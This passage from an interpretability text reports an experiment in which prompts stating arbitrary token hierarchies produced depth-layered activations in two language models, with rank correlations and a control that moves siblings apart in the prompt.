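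Corpus statistics can't explain a hierarchy that exists only in a prompt. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) wrote prompts that stated parent–child relations among arbitrary tokens, such as "P is the parent of A and B". They measured each token's average activation at the end of prompts that mention it. In Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the tokens formed layers by their depth in the stated tree. The rank correlation with depth was about 0.9 for trees with two levels of branching. For trees with four levels, it was 0.73 in Gemma-31B and 0.63 in Qwen-27B.

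The order of tokens in a prompt could create such a pattern, since siblings are usually listed together. When David and Fomin moved siblings apart in the list, the correlation with depth hardly changed, but siblings lost part of their closeness. That closeness therefore came partly from co-occurrence within the prompt, while the layers by depth did not. The layers also fit none of the arrangements in the earlier table, because parents and children were the pairs furthest apart, whereas they would be the closest under the fitted kernel, the Pythagorean embedding and the truncated Laplacian embedding.
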